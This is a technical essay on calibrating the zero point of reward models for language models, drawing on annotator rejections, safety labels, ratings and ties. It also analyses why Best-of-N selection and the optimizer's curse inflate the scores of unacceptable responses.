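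A reward model would underrate good responses if it treated an annotator's refusal to choose between them as a judgment of their quality. Suppose two excellent responses are equally good, and half of the annotators decline to choose between them. A plain logit fits that rate by giving each response a reward of log(0.5) = −0.69. Both responses would then fail a threshold of zero, even though every annotator would have accepted either one alone.

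Annotators are unlikely to follow the power logit exactly, since it implies that they would accept any response they saw alone, however bad. Gerasimou intends it for cases where every option is good enough. Annotators also have less reason to hesitate than a doctor, because little depends on their choice. A developer can check for hesitation by adding a second good response to menus that contain only one. If annotators apply a fixed threshold, they should reject the longer menus no more often than the shorter ones. A rise in rejections would suggest that some are avoiding a difficult comparison.

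Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) explain in *Chatbot Arena* that voters can continue the conversation until they identify a winner, and that those who are unsure can choose "tie" or "both are bad". Offering both buttons to unsure voters makes it harder to tell whether they found the answers close in quality or found both bad. Even so, Chen and colleagues' results suggest that hesitation doesn't explain the growth in rejections on Arena. As "both are bad" votes became more common for the same pairs of models, the share of votes that picked a winner fell by 1.62 percentage points a month, while the share of ties barely changed. If voters had been finding the answers harder to tell apart, ties should have become more common too.

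### Asking for the comparison and the verdict separately

Market researchers can reduce the effect of hesitation by asking two questions. The respondent first picks the best option, without being allowed to decline them all, and then says whether they would actually buy it. An annotator could likewise answer "Which response is better?" followed by "Would you accept it?" An annotator who can't decide between two good responses would have to pick one, perhaps almost at random, but could then accept it. The developer also gets a comparison from every pair, even when the annotator rejects the preferred response, whereas a single question with a "reject both" option would lose that comparison.

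The developer still has to work out how the two answers are related. If the impressions that made an annotator prefer a response also determine whether they accept it, the plain logit implies

$$P(\text{prefer } i \text{ and accept it}) = \frac{e^{R_i}}{\sum_j e^{R_j}} \times \frac{\sum_j e^{R_j}}{1+\sum_j e^{R_j}}.$$

The fraction on the left is the probability of preferring response i in a forced comparison. The fraction on the right is the probability of accepting something from the whole menu, which is the same whichever response the annotator prefers. For eight responses at −2, annotators would accept their preferred response 52% of the time, but only 12% of the time if they judged it afresh. The gap arises because annotators have often overrated the response they prefer, and the same mistake makes them more likely to accept it. For pairs, the gap is smaller, at 21% against 12%.

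A developer who wants to know whether a new user would accept the preferred response could ask a different annotator the second question. This would also avoid the risk that annotators are reluctant to reject a response they have just chosen as the best.

In *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024), annotators rated each response on several five-point scales, including one for helpfulness, and then chose between the two. When both responses had the same helpfulness score, annotators still consistently preferred one of them in 45.5% of cases. The comparisons therefore captured differences that the ratings missed, but they can't show how good a response is overall, which the ratings did record.

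### Whose threshold a rejection reflects

Annotators who judge every response on its merits can still disagree about how good is good enough. Suppose a response has a reward of −3 for the strict half of annotators and 1 for the lenient half. If it were the only response shown, 39% of all annotators would accept it. If they saw eight equally good responses with independent noise, 62% would accept one. A plain logit fitted to the 39% would predict 84%. Differences in strictness thus look much like shared noise in the data, because each annotator applies the same threshold to the whole menu. A developer who records which annotator gave each label can estimate a threshold for each person and then decide whose standard should define zero reward.

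Arena's voters become stricter with experience. Chen and colleagues found that, for the same pair of models in the same month, a vote was 2.56 percentage points more likely to be "both are bad" if the voter had already cast at least ten votes. Newcomers also became stricter over time. A first vote in August 2024 was 11.6 points more likely to reject both answers than a first vote on the same pair in May 2023. But voters didn't become harsher immediately after seeing a stronger model. Their thresholds seem to depend on long experience rather than on the answers they just saw, so it is more reasonable to assume that thresholds stay stable during a short annotation project.

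The threshold may also depend on what annotators imagine doing if they reject every response, such as asking again, searching the web or going without an answer. Liao, Saito and Sandroni (2026), in *Random Utility with Aggregation*, study a similar problem in demand estimation, where a shopper who buys none of the listed cereals might eat pancakes or an omelette. They prove that economists can treat these alternatives as a single outside option if either the mix of alternatives doesn't depend on which products are on the menu or each consumer ranks all the alternatives next to one another. In simulations that violated both conditions, combining the alternatives sometimes caused enough bias to reverse the estimated ranking of two products.

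The alternative that annotators imagine could change with the responses they are shown, if a good response made them more optimistic about asking again. A developer can reduce this problem by telling annotators exactly what the user would receive after a rejection, such as a message that no answer is available or a transfer to a person.

Instructions can also set the threshold for rejection directly. HelpSteer2-Preference required annotators to name a winner unless they chose "Neither response is valid", which the guidelines reserved for "egregious issues". If both responses needed improvement but had no critical errors, annotators still had to choose, and they were to prefer the shorter one if all else was equal. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) kept the label and also required both responses to score 1 or 2 out of 5 for helpfulness. A response with a score of 3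 could therefore miss the user's overall goal and still not qualify for rejection.

Arena sets no common standard. Chiang and colleagues asked for comparisons rather than scores because they thought it would be difficult to establish a consistent grading rubric for so many people. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes another public ranking of language models, in which users choose between "left preferred", "right preferred", "both good" and "both bad". The "both good" option is useful because it places both responses above the user's threshold, whereas a "tie" on Arena only implies that the two are similar.

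| | When people may reject both responses | Other ways to avoid naming a winner | How the project treats a rejection |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2-Preference | Only for egregious failures | Skip the task | Codes it as −100 and excludes it |
| HelpSteer3-Preference | Only for egregious failures, with both scoring 1 or 2 out of 5 | Flag the task as unsuitable | Removes the whole sample after one rejection |
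| Chatbot Arena | When the voter thinks both are bad | Vote for a tie or continue the conversation | Counts it as a tie |
| SEAL Showdown | When the user thinks both are bad | Choose "both good", or skip before seeing the responses | Counts it as a tie |

Arena's voters reject both answers about 17% of the time, and Chen and colleagues found that they declare a tie in another 18.7% of votes. The rejection rate depends on which models take part. To keep weak models from dominating the result, Gostev measured dissatisfaction only in contests between the top 25 models (talk summarised by AI Engineer, 2026). Wang, Bukharin and colleagues report that fewer than 10% of HelpSteer2-Preference samples had under three usable annotations because annotators had skipped the task or rejected both responses. The rejection rate can't be calculated from this figure, since a sample with five annotators could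 receive two rejections and still have three usable annotations.

A different threshold for rejection can change the scores substantially. If annotators reject a pair of equally good responses 17% of the time, a plain logit gives each response a reward of 0.9. If telling annotators to reject only egregious failures reduced the rate to 3%, each reward would rise to 2.8, although the responses hadn't changed. A developer who combined labels from the two sets of instructions would need to estimate a separate threshold for each.

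None of the four projects uses rejections to set a zero, and how each one processes them affects whether anyone else can. If every annotator independently had a 10% chance of rejecting a menu, HelpSteer3-Preference's rule would remove 27% of samples with three annotators and 41% of those with five. The remaining samples would contain no rejections, so a developer couldn't recover the zero by giving rejections more weight.

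Arena's public data distinguish a rejection of both answers from a tie, though its ranking has treated them alike. *Human level representation?*, a discussion on Hugging Face, quotes code that gives each model half a win in either case. One participant suggests instead counting a "both are bad" vote as a win for human intelligence over both models. This would add an outside option to the ranking, because every model would be scored relative to a competitor that wins whenever voters reject both answers. But that competitor's score would set a zero point for whole models, and a developer deciding whether to return a particular response needs a zero point for single responses.

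## Other ways to give a reward score a zero

An annotator can also judge one response at a time, as safe or unsafe, as good or bad, or on a scale from 0 to 4. Each kind of label can give a score a zero point, but these zero points mean different things, and only some mark what a user would accept.

The method most similar to the outside option is asking for a yes-or-no verdict on a single response. A developer who asks "Would you accept this response?" and trains an ordinary classifier on the answers is fitting the outside-option model to menus with only one response, where the probability of acceptance is σ(R). Other methods use a different question or process the answers in a way that moves the zero.

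### Safety labels and a virtual response

*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) applied this idea to harm. Annotators first labelled each response as safe if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories, such as hate speech, financial crime and self-harm, and as harmful otherwise. They then ranked responses to the same prompt by helpfulness and, separately, by harmlessness. The researchers trained an ordinary reward model on the helpfulness rankings and a second network, the cost model, on the harmlessness rankings and the safety labels. The cost model gives each response y a cost C(y), which is higher for more harmful responses.

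Harmlessness rankings alone would leave the cost without a zero. To supply one, Dai and colleagues imagined a virtual response $y_0$ that lies exactly on the boundary between safe and unsafe and has a cost of zero. They treated a "harmful" label as a comparison in which y was more harmful than $y_0$, and a "safe" label as the opposite result. The Bradley-Terry formula then gives

$$P(y \text{ is labelled harmful}) = \sigma\big(C(y) - C(y_0)\big) = \sigma\big(C(y)\big).$$

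Nobody has to write $y_0$, because only its cost enters the formula. Let $y_w$ be the response that annotators ranked as more harmful and $y_l$ the other one, and let s be +1 for a harmful label and −1 for a safe one. The loss for the pair is

$$-\log\sigma\big(C(y_w)-C(y_l)\big) - \log\sigma\big(s_w C(y_w)\big) - \log\sigma\big(s_l C(y_l)\big).$$

Suppose $y_w$ is harmful and has a cost of 2, while $y_l$ is safe and has a cost of −1. The comparison contributes 0.05 to the loss and the two labels contribute 0.44. Adding 2 to both costs doesn't change the comparison's contribution, but it raises the labels' contribution to 1.33 because the safe response now has a positive cost.

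Replacing C with −R turns the label terms into the outside-option model for a single response, with $y_0$ as the outside option. However, the zero marks a different standard. For example, a polite refusal to answer a harmless question has a low cost, but most users would reject it.

Dai and colleagues trained a cost model in each of three rounds, and a fourth on data from all three. The models ranked between 70% and 76% of test pairs correctly and put between 85% and 96% of responses on the correct side of zero. Classification accuracy was highest in the first round, when the language model's responses were almost evenly split between safe and harmful. From the second round, the researchers added prompts designed to provoke harmful responses, which may have made the labels harder to predict.

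They also tried using the output of a plain safety classifier as the cost when training the language model. This reduced harm much less than the joint cost model did, probably because a safety label doesn't distinguish a mildly harmful response from a dangerous one, while a ranking does. The experiment supports combining the two kinds of data for training, but it didn't test which method places the zero more accurately.

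Although the zero was well placed, the team lowered its threshold after the first round, from requiring the language model's average cost to be at most 0 to requiring at most −3. If the probabilities are accurate, annotators would label a response with a cost of −3 as harmful about 5% of the time. But nine responses at −4 and one at 6 also average −3, so a limit on the average doesn't set a standard for each response.

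### Can comparisons push a safe response across zero?

Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025) argue in *Certifiable Safe RLHF* that the joint loss has a structural flaw. For k responses to a prompt, annotators can make k(k − 1)/2 comparisons but assign only k safety labels, so 20 responses give 190 comparisons and 20 labels. When annotators compare two safe responses, the loss raises the cost of the less safe one. With enough comparisons, this could outweigh the safety label and give a safe response a positive cost.

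Their counterexample has a very safe response with a cost fixed at −0.9 and a slightly less safe one with an unknown cost $C_2$. Annotators label the second response safe but always rank it as more harmful than the first. For five responses, Pandit and colleagues assign all ten comparisons to this pair and all five labels to the second response, so the loss is

$$L(C_2) = -10\log\sigma(C_2 + 0.9) - 5\log\sigma(-C_2).$$

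At the minimum, the upward pressure from the comparisons equals the downward pressure from the labels:

$$10\,\big(1-\sigma(C_2+0.9)\big) = 5\,\sigma(C_2).$$

The solution is $C_2 \approx 0.12$, so the model would classify a response as unsafe that every annotator had labelled safe.

The arithmetic is correct, but the result depends on fixing the first response's cost, and training can change both costs. Costs of −4 and −2 satisfy the ranking and the labels, and they reduce the loss from 6.9 to 1.9. Lowering both costs further while widening the gap between them brings the loss arbitrarily close to zero. The counterexample also leaves out comparisons with an unsafe third response, which would lower $C_2$, though only slightly if that response already has a very high cost.

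The example also assumes that annotators never disagree. At costs of −0.9 and 0.12, the model predicts that 73% of them would rank the second response as more harmful, but in the example all of them do. Dai and colleagues reported that their annotators agreed on safety only 66.5% of the time.

If the comparisons and the labels come from one random-utility process, the objection fails. Suppose two responses have true costs of −2 and −1. Annotators rank the second as more harmful 73% of the time, and label the first harmful 12% of the time and the second 27%. The comparison loss is lowest when the second cost is 1 higher than the first, and the label loss is lowest when the costs are −2 and −1. The true costs minimize both losses, so the combined loss would have the same minimum with a thousand comparisons per label as with one. More comparisons would only make the estimate of the gap between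 the costs more precise.

The ratio of comparisons to labels matters if the two imply different scores. Annotators might discriminate more sharply between two responses than between a response and an abstract boundary, much as Arena's voters did between versions of the same model. Suppose the labels imply costs of −1 and −0.2, but the comparisons imply a gap of 1.6 instead of 0.8. When comparisons greatly outnumber labels, the comparisons determine the gap and the labels determine only the overall level, so the fitted costs are about −1.47 and 0.13. The second response then fails, even though only 45% of annotators would call it harmful.

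For Best-of-N, the opposite error is more worrying. If the labels imply costs of 1 and 0.2, the same distortion turns them into 1.47 and −0.13. The less harmful response then passes, even though 55% of annotators would call it harmful. Selection favours responses like this one, which are unacceptable but better than their rivals.

Letting annotators reject a whole menu avoids the imbalance between the number of comparisons and the number of chances to reject. Showing five responses in all ten possible pairs, for example, gives annotators ten chances to reject, one with each comparison. Rejections and comparisons may still differ in how noisy they are.

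Pandit and colleagues also tested Safe RLHF's cost model against their own, which they trained only on safety labels for 2,500 responses. Their language model answered 1,000 prompts, and human experts judged the responses that each cost model passed. Safe RLHF's model passed 230 responses, of which 94.3% were safe. Their own model passed 898, and 93.8% of those were safe, so Safe RLHF's zero was much too strict for these responses.

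This is the pattern we would expect if the objection were right, but the experiment can't show that comparisons caused it, because the two cost models also differed in their starting networks, training data and definitions of harm. Pandit and colleagues offer another explanation, that the older model reacted to alarming words. For example, it classified as unsafe a response advising a novelist that nobody can realistically pick a lock without a lockpick.

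They also use their cost model in Best-of-N, by subtracting a large penalty from the reward of any response whose cost exceeds a threshold. They prove that if the penalty is large enough and at least one of the N responses meets the threshold, the selected response's cost will exceed the threshold by no more than a chosen margin. This guarantee covers only the estimated cost, so it can't prevent a false acceptance when the cost model underestimates the harm. Pandit and colleagues acknowledge that with estimation errors, raising N may no longer lead to the best response.

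### Good and bad labels

Many products collect a thumbs-up or thumbs-down on individual responses. Two methods from 2024 train language models on these labels. They show that a reward of zero can easily mean something other than the threshold of acceptability, even though the labels look like answers to "Would you accept this response?"

Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, trained language models on responses marked as desirable or undesirable. Their method has no separate reward model. A response's reward is the logarithm of how much more likely the trained language model is to produce it than the starting model was:

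$$r(x,y) = \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}.$$

Training raises the rewards of desirable responses above a reference point $z_0$ and lowers those of undesirable ones below it. Ethayarajh and colleagues define $z_0$ as the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the trained model and the reference model, which is the average reward of the trained model's responses. The highest reward for a prompt can't be below the average, so at least one response to every prompt scores at or above the reference point, even if annotators would reject every response. In practice, they estimated one reference point for each batch of training examples, so the zero also depended on which other prompts were in the batch.

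In most of their experiments, the researchers also derived the labels from existing comparisons rather than from judgments of single responses. They marked each preferred response as desirable and the other as undesirable, which they call a "naive assumption", so one response was labeled desirable even if both were bad.

Jung, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Binary Classifier Optimization for Large Language Model Alignment*, used the same kind of reward but trained it as a classifier of thumbs-up and thumbs-down responses. They placed the zero halfway between the average rewards of the two groups. The groups can contain different prompts, however. If a language model writes well but codes badly, most thumbs-up labels will come from writing prompts and most thumbs-down labels from coding prompts. To correct for this, they weighted each thumbs-down label by the estimated odds that a response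 to that prompt gets a thumbs-up.

This correction suits their purpose, because adding a constant to all the rewards for a prompt doesn't change which language model is best. But it would remove a reward model's standard of acceptability, because it gives the two labels equal total weight on every prompt, which shifts scores just as rebalancing a dataset does. If 10% of responses to a coding prompt get a thumbs-up, every score for that prompt comes out 2.2 too high, while on a writing prompt with 90% approval, every score comes out 2.2 too low. The correction therefore raises scores most on hard prompts, where a threshold is most needed.

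In *RLBFF*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) train a reward model to judge whether a response satisfies a stated principle, such as accuracy or clarity. The score is the log-probability the model assigns to "Yes" minus the log-probability it assigns to "No", so a score of zero means that both answers are equally likely under the model. The score of one response doesn't depend on any other response.

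The labels come from written feedback by more than 7,000 annotators. A language model extracted 1.2 million principles from this feedback, each marked "yes", "no" or "partially". The researchers discarded the 13.8% marked "partially", because it was unclear whether that meant 10% or 90%. They then kept only principles for which all the annotators of a response had raised a similar point, which left about 100,000. These filters made the labels more reliable but may also have removed many borderline cases, which are the most informative about where the zero belongs.

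With the same prompts and responses, their model scored 83.6% on RM-Bench, a test of choosing the better response, compared with 78.5% for a Bradley-Terry model. On a second test, JudgeBench, it scored 76.3% against 68.9%. These results show that yes-or-no labels can produce good rankings, but the tests don't measure how many unacceptable responses score above zero. Each zero also applies to only one principle, so an accurate answer to the wrong question could pass on accuracy and still be useless. For a zero that covers the whole response, a developer would have to combine several principles or ask annotators about overall acceptability.

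### Rating scales

A rating scale supplies several reference points. In HelpSteer2-Preference, Wang and colleagues trained a reward model to predict helpfulness ratings, where 0 means not helpful, 3 mostly helpful and 4 perfectly helpful. Its predictions typically stayed between 0 and 4, so a developer could discard every response that scored below 3. The model scored 93.0% on RewardBench, another test of ranking, while the best model trained only on comparisons scored 92.7%.

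Combining the two kinds of data improved the ranking, but the scores no longer followed the ratings' scale. The researchers started from the ratings model, continued training on comparisons, and then extrapolated the resulting change in the network's weights. Accuracy rose to 94.1%, but the scores on RewardBench ranged from −33.5 to 2.65, so a cutoff of 3 would have rejected every response. Safe RLHF guards against this drift by keeping the safety labels in the loss alongside the comparisons.

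Ratings have two other weaknesses as a standard. One annotator's 3 can be another's 4, which is why RLBFF favors yes-or-no labels. A model that predicts the average rating also hides disagreement. If 60% of annotators give a response 4 and the rest give it 1, its average is 2.8. It would fail a cutoff of 3 even though most annotators consider it better than "mostly helpful". A developer who wants the probability of acceptance should train the model to predict the share of ratings at or above the cutoff instead of the average.

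### What absolute labels cost

Single-response labels contain information about quality that comparisons discard, but they also contain errors that comparisons cancel. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Pointwise or Pairwise*, analyse rewards of the form

$$r(x,y) = f(x,y) + b(x),$$

where b(x) can be any quantity that depends only on the prompt. They compare fitting the observed rewards directly with fitting the differences between rewards for the same prompt. Taking differences cancels b(x), which removes an error that arises when the model can't represent it. But differences can also be noisier, and for linear models Lee and colleagues find that neither method is always better.

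They measure error after subtracting each prompt's average, because their aim is to choose the best response. b(x) is a nuisance for that purpose, but it may be the most important part of the reward for a standard of acceptability. The developer should remove b(x) if it is low because the prompt happened to get a strict annotator, but needs to keep it if it is low because the language model can't answer the prompt. Having several annotators judge responses to each prompt would help distinguish these two causes.

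Training on absolute labels also doesn't guarantee fewer false acceptances. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) compares training on single labels with training on pairs, for models that score individual steps of reasoning. The model trained on pairs accepted 61.75% of incorrect steps, while the one trained on single labels accepted 67.26%. This happened even though a pairwise loss only widens the gap between scores. It can leave a correct step at 0.85 and an incorrect one at 0.80, so both may pass a cutoff. Better separation between correct and incorrect steps apparently mattered more than having labels that fix the level of the scores. Both rates would be too high for a system that relied on the cutoff.

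### Why a tie supplies no zero

An annotator who calls two responses equally good has judged the gap between them, not their level. One way to add ties to the Bradley-Terry model is

$$P(\text{tie}) = \frac{\nu\, e^{(r_1+r_2)/2}}{e^{r_1}+e^{r_2}+\nu\, e^{(r_1+r_2)/2}},$$

where ν controls how common ties are. Adding c to both scores multiplies every term by $e^c$, which cancels. With ν = 1, two responses that both score 3 tie a third of the time, and so do two that both score −3. In the outside-option model, by contrast, annotators would reject the first pair 2% of the time and the second pair 91% of the time.

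Pandit and colleagues compared their language model with a rival called P-SACPO for harmlessness, and human evaluators judged 948 of the 1,172 comparisons to be ties. These ties don't show whether both models' responses were harmless or both were harmful.

Removing the tie button doesn't help. HelpSteer2-Preference had none, but its annotators' preferences still averaged to zero in 22% of samples. That zero means only that the annotators as a group had no clear favourite.

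| Label | What zero means | Information about ranking | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Option to reject the whole menu | Even odds between the response and rejection | The chosen response, unless the annotator rejects all | A rejection doesn't separate the responses on the menu |
| Safety labels with comparisons (Dai and colleagues) | Even chance of a harmful label | Every pair | A safe response can be useless |
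| Desirable or undesirable (Ethayarajh and colleagues) | The trained model's average reward | None between responses with the same label | Some response always reaches zero |
| Thumbs up or down, matched by prompt (Jung and colleagues) | Midpoint between the two groups' average rewards | None between responses with the same label | Raises scores on hard prompts |
| Yes or no for a principle (RLBFF) | "Yes" and "No" equally likely | None between responses with the same label | Covers one aspect of quality |
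| Rating from 0 to 4 | "Not helpful"; the developer picks a higher cutoff | Only differences large enough to change the rating | Annotators use the scale differently |
| Tie | Nothing, since only the gap matters | The two responses are close | Both may be good or both bad |

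## Why the best of many bad responses scores well

A zero that is right for a response drawn at random can still be too lenient for the winner of Best-of-N. Suppose a language model can't produce an acceptable response to some prompt, and 5% of its responses score above zero by mistake. If the system draws one response, the chance of a false acceptance is 5%. If it draws N, the winner passes whenever at least one response does, which happens with probability

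$$1 - 0.95^N.$$

The chance that the reward model overrates at least one response is 34% for N = 8 and 81% for N = 32. Its error rate per response is the same in both cases, but 32 responses give it 32 chances to make a mistake, and if it overrates any of them, Best-of-N returns an overrated response.

The same reasoning gives the distribution of the winner's score. If F(s) is the share of responses to a prompt that score at or below s, the winner scores at or below s only when all N responses do, which has probability $F(s)^N$. As N grows, the outcome depends on a smaller part of the distribution. At N = 64, about half of winners come from the top 1% of responses, as Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) note in *Whether or Where?*. Developers usually test reward models by their average accuracy, which a fault confined to that top 1% would barely change.

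### The optimizer's curse

Scores are also inflated when some responses are acceptable. Suppose the true rewards of responses to a hard prompt follow a normal distribution with a mean of −2 and a standard deviation of 1, so about 2% of responses are acceptable. The reward model adds an independent, normally distributed error with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1. Scores then have a mean of −2 and a standard deviation of √2, or 1.41. The largest of 32 draws from a standard normal distribution averages 2.07, so the winner's average score is

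$$-2 + 1.41 \times 2.07 = 0.93.$$

Quality and error contribute equally to the variation in scores, so on average only half of the winner's lead over a typical response comes from higher quality. The winner's true reward averages −0.54. The reward model scores a random response correctly on average, but it overrates the winner by about 1.5.

Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*, a paper on business decisions. In their example, three options are each worth zero, and an analyst estimates their values with a standard error of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so an analyst who chooses that option should expect to be disappointed by that amount.

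The curse is weaker when the options differ more in true value. In Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction to the paper, the expected disappointment falls to 0.54 when the true values are 1 apart and to 0.07 when they are 3 apart. The original paper gave 0.22 and 0.00 because of a simulation error. Best-of-N is more exposed to the curse than most business decisions, since samples from one language model are often close in quality.

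Smith and Winkler recommend Bayesian adjustment, which pulls each estimate toward what the analyst expected beforehand. In the normal example, a response with score s has an expected true reward of −2 + (s + 2)/2, which reaches zero when s is 2. The adjustment requires knowing how good the language model's responses to that prompt usually are.

Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, derive a general formula for the effect. They study language models that rewrite their own instructions, score the rewrites on a small set of test questions and keep the best one if it beats the current version. Let s be the standard deviation of the candidates' true quality, e the standard deviation of the independent errors, and $\kappa_N$ the average of the largest of N standard normal draws. Their result simplifies to

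$$\text{average overstatement of the winner} = \frac{e^2}{\sqrt{s^2+e^2}}\,\kappa_N.$$

With s = e = 1 and N = 32, this gives the 1.5 found above. The overstatement grows without limit as N rises, but slowly. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) gives $\sqrt{2\log N}$ as an upper bound on $\kappa_N$ that becomes accurate for large N. The actual value of $\kappa_N$ is 1.03 for N = 4, 1.77 for N = 16 and 3.24 for N = 1,000, so 1,000 samples would raise the overstatement only to 2.3.

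Hu and Tang's model also includes an error that all candidates share. A reward model might, for example, overrate every response to a prompt about an unfamiliar subject. If half of the error variance in the normal example were shared, the overstatement due to selection would fall from 1.5 to 0.8, because the shared error doesn't affect which response scores highest. But the shared error would still move every score for that prompt up or down, typically by 0.7, and an upward shift can push a whole set of unacceptable responses over a threshold.

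A threshold adds a second round of selection. Hu and Tang consider a single candidate whose true value is one standard error below zero. Its measurement error averages zero overall, but 1.53 standard errors in the cases where it scores above zero. Any response that passes when it should have failed has a positive error, even when N = 1.

Each generation in the experiments had four rewrites. When the test set had 16 questions, the best rewrite's true lead over the average rewrite was between 1% and 51% of its measured lead. In a pre-registered study, the final instructions scored 13 to 20 percentage points higher on the 16 questions used for selection than on questions the loop had never used. With 256 questions, the difference was 1 to 5 points. The formula, adjusted because the loop keeps only apparent improvements, predicted an average overstatement of 9.0 points for first-generation rewrites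 chosen on 16 questions. The observed average was 9.1, although predictions for individual settings were off by several points.

Hu and Tang could reduce the noise by adding test questions. A reward model usually gives a response the same wrong score each time, so rescoring the winner with the same model wouldn't expose the error.

### False acceptances on hard prompts

Rho and Lee argue that false acceptances become more common as N grows if the prompt is hard. Let p be the probability that a single response is acceptable. They first condition on the number k of acceptable responses among the N samples. If $a_{k,N}$ is the probability of a false acceptance given that number, then

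$$P_{FA}(N) = \sum_{k=0}^{N} \binom{N}{k} p^k (1-p)^{N-k}\, a_{k,N}.$$

Next, they hold k fixed and add one unacceptable response. If the previous winner was a false acceptance, it either still wins or loses to the new response, which is also unacceptable and scores even higher. If the previous winner was acceptable or didn't pass, the new response may produce a false acceptance. So $a_{k,N}$ can rise but never fall, and this step is rigorous.

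The extra sample could also be acceptable, and then it can only help. Rearranging Rho and Lee's expression for the change from N to N + 1 gives

$$P_{FA}(N+1) - P_{FA}(N) = (1-p)\,G - p\,L,$$

where G is the average increase in the chance of a false acceptance when the extra response is unacceptable, and L is the average decrease when it is acceptable. Rho and Lee conclude that the change is positive on hard prompts, because p is small enough to make the negative part negligible.

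That last step is heuristic, because G also shrinks. Once an unacceptable response has almost certainly passed, another one makes little difference. In the opening example, where 5% of unacceptable responses pass, the 33rd response adds about 1 percentage point to the chance of a false acceptance, and the 129th adds less than 0.01. If acceptable responses always scored higher than unacceptable ones, even a 0.1% chance of drawing an acceptable response would by then make the chance of a false acceptance fall. Rho and Lee limit their claim to cases where N is not too large, but don't say how large that is. Their film-review experiment, in which false acceptances doubled by N = 32, is consistent with the rising part of the curve.

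How long the rise lasts depends on whether acceptable responses outscore unacceptable ones. The table gives the probability of a false acceptance in three cases, still with a 5% error rate. In the last column, 90% of acceptable responses pass, and passing responses have the same score distribution whether or not they are acceptable.

| N | No response is acceptable | 2% are acceptable and always outscore the rest | 2% are acceptable but score no higher among those that pass |
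|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 8 | 34% | 29% | 31% |
| 32 | 81% | 42% | 65% |
| 128 | 99.9% | 8% | 73% |

In the middle column, false acceptances peak at 44% near N = 25 and then fall, because the system eventually draws an acceptable response and selects it. In the last column, the system draws acceptable responses just as often, but its scores don't distinguish them from the unacceptable ones that pass, so false acceptances level off at 73%. The normal example lies between these cases, with false acceptances rising from 6% at N = 1 to a peak of about 69% near N = 40, then falling to 35% at N = 1,000.

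### When good and bad responses compete

For large N, we can treat Best-of-N as a contest between the best-scoring acceptable response and the best-scoring unacceptable one. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026) analyse this contest in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, for problems whose answers are either correct or incorrect. If each response is correct with probability p, a large sample contains about pN correct responses and (1 − p)N incorrect ones, and Best-of-N succeeds if the highest-scoring response is correct.

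Ordinary tests of reward models measure how often a correct response outscores an incorrect one. If this happens more than half the time, drawing a second sample improves accuracy. With many samples, accuracy depends on how high the top scores of correct and incorrect responses are. If both sets of scores are normally distributed, the highest score eventually comes from the set with the larger standard deviation, even if its average is lower. A reward model can therefore give correct responses higher scores on average and still select incorrect ones almost every time when N is large enough.

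Yano and colleagues estimate where the incorrect responses catch up. If correct responses have the higher mean, $\mu_c > \mu_w$, but incorrect ones have the wider spread, $\sigma_w > \sigma_c$, the crossover is roughly at

$$N^\star = e^{d^2/2}, \qquad d = \frac{\mu_c-\mu_w}{\sigma_w-\sigma_c}.$$

Suppose correct responses score 1 point higher on average than incorrect ones. If the incorrect responses' standard deviation is larger by 0.5, the crossover is at about 7 samples. If it is larger by 0.25, the crossover is at about 3,000. A developer would have to measure both standard deviations accurately to know which case applied.

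The formula also leaves out p. On a hard prompt where 2% of responses are correct, there are 49 incorrect responses for every correct one. The incorrect group gets many more draws from its upper tail, so it should catch up sooner than the formula implies.

Even when Best-of-N selects a correct response for large enough $N$, an imperfect reward model makes the chance of failure fall slowly. If the model always scored correct responses above incorrect ones, that chance would fall exponentially, roughly as $e^{-pN}$, where $p$ is the chance that a single response is correct. Yano and colleagues show that with normally distributed scores, it falls only roughly as a power of $N$.

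### Why the tail of the error matters

A high score can come from a good response or from a large error, and large samples contain both. A response that scores 5 might have a true reward of 0 and an error of 5, or a true reward of 1 and an error of 4. The smaller error is more likely, so the score is evidence that the response is good. The strength of that evidence depends on how quickly errors become rarer as they get larger. The table gives the ratio between the probability densities of the two errors for three error distributions and three scores.

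| Error distribution | Score of 5 | Score of 11 | Score of 101 | Winner's true reward as N grows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 90 | 36,000 | Over 10⁴³ | Approaches the best possible |
| Laplace, scale 1 | 2.7 | 2.7 | 2.7 | Levels off above the average |
| Student's t, 3 degrees of freedom | 2.2 | 1.4 | 1.04 | Falls back to the average |

With normal errors, the higher the score, the stronger the evidence of quality. Laplace errors have exponential tails, so the evidence stops getting stronger as the score rises. Student's t errors have heavy tails, and extreme errors are common enough that a very high score is hardly evidence of quality. Gui and colleagues prove the three outcomes in the last column, assuming that true rewards have an upper limit and that errors don't depend on quality.

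*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves a related result for responses that score above a threshold. If the errors are independent of quality and have sufficiently heavier tails than the true rewards, then as the threshold rises, the average true reward of the responses that pass falls back to the average for all responses. On a hard prompt, that average is unacceptable, so an extremely high threshold would not give a developer reliable responses. If the errors have light tails and true rewards have no upper limit, the average true reward above the threshold rises without limit.

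Independence is a strong assumption. Kwa and colleagues give a counterexample in which errors are light-tailed and average zero at every level of quality. True rewards follow a standard normal distribution, and only responses with true rewards between −1 and 1 have scoring errors, which are normal with a standard deviation of 2. Extreme scores then come almost entirely from these responses, and the average true reward of the highest-scoring ones tends to zero.

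The result can be worse if the reward model is least consistent about bad responses. Gui and colleagues prove that if the model's errors are normally distributed and their spread depends on the response's quality, the winner's true reward tends toward the level where the spread is greatest as N grows. If that level is below average, Best-of-N eventually does worse than choosing at random. In their simulations, one score that ranked 83% of pairs correctly still led to lower quality at large N.

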